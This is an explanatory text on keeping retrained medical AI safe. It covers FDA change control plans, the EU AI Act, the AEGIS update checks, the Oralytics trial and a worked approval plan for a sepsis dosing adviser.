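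## Writing the standards down before the system learns

A hospital may require a 90% probability of benefit in January, then settle for 80% in December because the new version of its system has reached 83%. This can happen without dishonesty, because the developers have spent a year on the version and someone can always find a reason why this case is different. A written plan dated before the results exist doesn't prevent such a change, but it lets everyone else see it.

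### The US change control plan

For a medical device in the United States, the predetermined change control plan can serve this purpose. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the August 2025 edition of the guidance, recommends three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the changed device must reach. For the sepsis adviser, one entry might be a yearly retraining on new records.
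- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol reduces the risks.

The regulator reviews the plan along with the device, so the listed changes don't each need a new submission. FDA Law Blog (2025), writing about the previous edition, notes that the FDA wants only a "limited number" of changes in a plan. The agency also wants to know whether each update will be automatic or manual, when it will happen, and how many of the installed devices will get it.

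FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the same edition, explains what happens when an update fails. The manufacturer first checks that the plan lists the change, then that the change followed the plan's methods and met its performance specifications. If so, the manufacturer documents the update and releases it. Otherwise, the plan does not cover the update and the ordinary rules for changed devices apply, which in most cases means a new submission.

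The manufacturer can't easily avoid the plan's standards by editing them, because the FDA generally has to review a revised plan too. If the plan required fewer deaths by day 90 and a new version of the adviser didn't achieve that, its developers couldn't switch to counting hospital deaths and release it anyway.

Many devices reach the US market by showing that they are as safe and effective as an older device. If the older device has a plan, the new one must match the version the FDA authorised, before any changes made under the plan. This also protects against the gradual decline that a series of "no worse" updates can cause, because a new device can't use a slightly worse updated version as its standard.

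The plan is optional and the guidance isn't binding, though a US statute gives authorised plans legal effect. A more serious limitation is that the three parts don't settle what "performance" should mean. The manufacturer proposes a specification and FDA reviewers judge it. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) includes software for ventilator settings among its worked examples, so plans aren't only for diagnostic tools. Accuracy may be enough for software that outlines a tumour, but a plan that measured the adviser by blood pressure could have all three parts and still allow a version that kills more patients.

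### Predetermined changes and feedback loops in EU law

Article 43(4) of the European Union's AI Act contains a similar rule. After any "substantial modification", a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the law's requirements. For a system that continues to learn on the market, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation at the first assessment.

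This is of limited use to a device manufacturer. Afdideh and colleagues point out that the Medical Device Regulation still applies alongside the AI Act, and that no EU law yet offers an equivalent of the US plan. A manufacturer could therefore satisfy Article 43(4) and still need a new assessment of the same update under the device rules. It also remains unclear which modifications are substantial.

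Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after they reach the market to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any feedback loops that remain. One such loop made the sepsis alert disappear after retraining because the alert had saved so many patients. It is less clear whether the article covers the adviser, which stays locked in use and learns only when its developers retrain it. The loop does the same damage in either case, so the developers would be wise to act as if the article applied.

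Neither provision binds device manufacturers yet. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, which will now apply to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028.

### A US discussion paper on generative AI

Plans of this kind suit a program with a fixed set of inputs and outputs. They are harder to write for generative AI, which produces text or other content in response to open-ended requests. The FDA's device centre published a discussion paper on the technology in August 2026 and took comments until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't commit the agency to anything.

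Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a discussion paper that would rate a device's risk on two scales. One runs from giving information to acting without supervision, and the other measures how much harm a wrong output could do. A program that shows a risk score would rank lower on the first scale than one that tells a doctor to start a vasopressor. Almost anything that influences a dose in septic shock would rank near the top of the second.

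Since nobody can test every possible question and answer, the centre is considering an approach closer to how doctors qualify. A device would first take benchmark tests of clinical knowledge, safety and communication. The manufacturer would then have to confirm that the device works in real or realistic clinical conditions. Depending on the risk, this could involve old patient records, a silent run on live data, actors playing patients, or a randomised trial.

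The paper also discusses whether regulators could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That seems reasonable for a program whose mistakes show up quickly. It would work badly for the adviser, because a rise in deaths from 20% to 22% could take almost a year of one hospital's admissions to trigger an alarm. Repeating the benchmark tests wouldn't help much either, since a program can keep its medical knowledge and still give harmful advice.

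Change control is harder for the many devices that run on another company's general model, because that company may alter the model on its own schedule. A device manufacturer can promise to test every change it makes itself, but it can test the other company's changes only after finding out about them.

### AEGIS and its four decisions

The US guidance and EU law leave the actual numbers to the manufacturer. AEGIS, the update-checking software described earlier, comes from the Karolinska Institute in Sweden and shows what such numbers might look like. The journal version appeared in October 2026. In its sepsis test, the program worked through these checks in order and stopped at the first that applied:

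| Check on the new version | Decision |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity below 0.65 | Reject |
| Sensitivity below 0.66, specificity below 0.60, or sensitivity more than 0.015 below the first version's | Clinical review |
| 30% to 70% of 34 monitored measurements have shifted in the new patients | Conditional approval, with closer monitoring |
| None of these | Approve |

A separate alarm monitors the version already in use. It goes off if that version's sensitivity on the newest patients falls below 0.65, if it performs clearly worse on them than on the fixed test patients, or if more than 90% of the measurements have shifted. Having a separate alarm is sensible because rejecting a bad update doesn't help patients if the version in use is failing too.

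The first model and ten retrained ones gave these results:

| Round | Records added | Sensitivity | Specificity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None (first model) | 0.723 | 0.933 | Approve |
| 1–5 | Same hospital | 0.742–0.753 | 0.926–0.932 | Approve |
| 6 | Half from a second hospital | 0.809 | 0.881 | Conditional approval |
| 7 | 3,000 from the first hospital | 0.702 | 0.950 | Clinical review |
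| 8 | 100 with grossly distorted measurements | 0.697 | 0.956 | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | 3,000 from the first hospital | 0.824 | 0.856 | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 with corrupted labels and measurements | 0.428 | 0.999 | Reject, with alarm |

The rejection in round 10 is the clearest success. The researchers had reversed 80% of the sepsis labels and 30% of the others, and the resulting model fell far below the floor of 0.65. Its AUROC was still 0.912, compared with 0.922 for the first model, because it could still rank patients by risk even though it flagged far too few of them. A plan that tested only AUROC would probably have accepted it.

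Round 8 is harder to defend. The software approved that version even though its sensitivity was 0.026 below the first version's, a bigger drop than the one that sent round 7 to clinicians. Afdideh and colleagues explain that the full system defers the comparison with the first version in this situation, while a simpler configuration would have sent the new version for review. They argue that an alarm about the old version strengthens the case for releasing the new one. That holds only if the new version is better, and a drop in sensitivity is a reason to check whether it is.

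The thresholds also leave a gap. If 80% of the measurements have shifted, the drift is too large for conditional approval but too small to set off the alarm, so the new version could get an ordinary approval, even though a version with only 50% shifted would get closer monitoring.

Round 9 passed every check, but nobody had decided whether its extra detections justified its extra false alarms. If about 9% of the 4,067 test patients had sepsis, as in the first training set, the round 9 version would find about 36 more cases than the first version and raise about 285 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile on a well-staffed ward but not where nurses already ignore alerts. The rule compared sensitivity with the first version's but required only that specificity be at least 0.60, so extra false alarms did not count against a version unless its specificity fell below that floor.

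A rejection also didn't remove the bad data. The preprint describes adding every batch to the training set whatever the decision, so corrupted records made up just over half of the set after round 10. An eleventh version would have trained on them again. In real use, the design calls for experts to review new labels first, a step the hospital shouldn't skip when it is short of staff.

Detecting a shift requires data from many patients. When the researchers compared real batches from two hospitals, the software flagged the difference in 11% of batches of 200 patients and in all batches of 500, with no false alarms. The invented hospital would need about six months of admissions to fill a batch of 500.

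A second test, on software that outlines brain tumours, shows how a small tolerance can let losses add up. The score was the overlap between the program's outline and an expert's, where 1 is perfect. After seven rounds the released version scored 0.742. The next five scored 0.723, 0.714, 0.706, 0.707 and 0.698, and the rule rejected them all for falling below 0.742. With a tolerance slightly above 0.019, it would have approved the first of the five. Each approved version would then have become the standard for the next, so the other four would also have passed. The total loss would have been 0.044, more than twice the tolerance.

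These gates test only predictive performance, not whether patients did better. The sepsis model couldn't have helped a doctor on the first day of intensive care, because it used measurements from the whole stay, including its length.

Gates like these could catch a broken version of the sepsis adviser before it reached anyone. A version that passed would still need a comparison of deaths, because a fixed set of past patients can't show who would have survived on a new dose.

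### Learning during the trial

AEGIS checks finished versions one at a time. Oralytics, a phone-based system that encourages people to brush their teeth, kept learning during its trial. Trella, Zhang and colleagues describe it in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2025). Twice a day, before the usual brushing times, Oralytics decided whether to send a prompt. A sensor in the toothbrush recorded any brushing that followed.

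The researchers fixed the reward before the registered trial began:

reward = brushing quality − cost of the prompt

Brushing quality is the number of seconds spent brushing, minus the seconds spent pressing too hard, with a maximum of 180. The cap prevents very long sessions, such as ten minutes of scrubbing, from raising the score further. The penalty for sending a prompt applies only if the person has recently had many, and it takes account of whether they were already brushing well. Without the penalty, the program might send a prompt every time, because each one could help a little that day. Each prompt could also teach people to ignore the next, and the program doesn't plan ahead, so the penalty stands in for that later harm.

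About 80 people took part for 70 days each. The program always had some chance of sending a prompt and some chance of not sending one, so the two could be compared throughout. The published analysis is mainly about whether the program learned anything. Reruns with resampled data suggested that in some situations it had learned when prompts help, but in others the apparent learning could have been luck. The analysis doesn't show that participants' teeth got healthier, and the team planned a randomised comparison as the next phase.

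Oralytics shows that a program can change during a trial while its definition of success stays fixed. It also had advantages that the sepsis adviser lacks: results arrived within hours, the program made up to 140 decisions for each person, and an unhelpful prompt was merely annoying.

### Continuous trials or fixed versions

In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (2025), Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu propose that trials of medical AI should normally let the system adapt while it is being tested, with continuous monitoring. The usual approach is to develop a model, freeze it, test it and install it. They think this suits modern systems badly because the effect on patients depends on the model, its users, its instructions and the hospital's routines, all of which keep changing. They would test all of these together as one system.

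Freezing the software during a trial has a drawback. A trial of the adviser at one hospital would take 12 years, and by then nobody would still be using the program it tested. Even with the software frozen, staff may follow its advice more often in the second year than in the first.

But an average over a changing system may not describe any version that a hospital can install. Suppose three versions of the adviser each treat a third of the patients in a trial. Compared with the control group, the first lowers the death rate by 2 percentage points, the second lowers it by 4, and the third raises it by 3. The average is a reduction of 1 point, but the hospital keeps the third version, which increases deaths. A continuous trial could report results for each version separately, but each version would then need as many patients as a separate trial.

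Where errors are mild and results come quickly, as with Oralytics, it is reasonable to test the learning procedure and accept it if it usually improves care. This is harder to justify in sepsis, even if the long-run average is good, because a bad version could guide the treatment of hundreds of patients before the first 90-day results arrived.

It seems better to test fixed versions of the adviser in a trial that never closes. Each year's version would enter as a new arm, and the best version so far would stay as the comparison. With twenty hospitals and 30 extra days for late death registrations, each comparison would take about 11 months, finishing just before the next retraining.

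### A completed plan for the sepsis adviser

The plan below assumes that those 20 hospitals take part. The numbers are invented, and patients and clinicians would have to agree on them before the first patient enters.

| Entry | What the plan says | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Adults with sepsis and low blood pressure who had not chosen comfort care before the first advice; one definition, applied to the original measurements | Billing codes change with hospital habits |
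| Permitted changes | One retraining a year on new records; inputs, reward and the range of doses stay fixed | Anything more is a different treatment |
| Comparator | The best version proven so far, running at the same time | Comparing with the latest version allows slow decline |
| Endpoint | Death from any cause within 90 days of admission, wherever it happens, including after a later move to comfort care; daily function at day 90 reported beside it | Discharge habits can't change the count |
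| Date of the count | 120 days after the last patient enters | Some deaths reach the register late |
| Harm limit | At most 5 extra patients per 1,000 lose fingers or toes, judged by the top of the 95% confidence interval | Better survival could hide these injuries |
| Data source | Death register for deaths; hospital records for doses; two clinicians who don't know the version for injuries | Hospitals miss deaths elsewhere, and injuries need judgement |
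| Missing data | Trace all but 1% of patients; repeat the analysis with those untraced on the new version dying at twice the usual rate | An approval shouldn't depend on a guess |
| Method of attribution | Assign each patient to a version at random and analyse by that version; log the advice, who saw it and the dose given | Severity can't bias the comparison, and the log exposes feedback |
| Margin | None for an ordinary retraining, which must prove better; 1 percentage point if the change removes a costly test, with a total loss of 1 point across all such changes | Small permitted losses add up |
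| Schedule of analyses | Checks for harm at months 3 and 6; one analysis for benefit at the end | Half the 90-day results arrive only after enrolment ends |
| Subgroups | Shock on arrival, weakened immune system, age 80 or over | Each has a medical reason to respond differently |
| Who decides | A committee of clinicians, patients and an independent statistician; developers answer questions but don't vote | The developers have a year's work at stake |
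| When to roll back | A chart alarm for deaths, or a serious injury after advice far outside normal doses; also stop the trial if a harm check gives a 90% probability of more deaths | Waiting for proof of harm costs lives |

The 1-point margin would need a trial of about 50,000 patients, so the developers couldn't use it as a shortcut.

The plan is most useful when a result is disappointing. Suppose 1,200 of 6,000 patients die under the old version and 1,150 of 6,000 under the new one. The death rate is 0.8 percentage points lower, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.3 points better to 0.6 points worse. This doesn't establish that the new version is better, so the old one stays in use.

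That decision may be wrong. If the gain is real, keeping the old version means about 170 more deaths a year across the 20 hospitals. Anyone who finds this unacceptable should write in a different rule before the trial, such as a second trial for any version that narrowly fails the first. If they add the rule afterwards, they will have chosen it because they know which version it favours.

The committee can also approve a new version for only some patients. If the new version proves better overall but raises deaths among patients with weakened immune systems, the committee can keep the old version's advice for those patients and approve the new one for everyone else. The plan should state that option in advance too, or someone will cite the positive overall result and install the new version for everybody.
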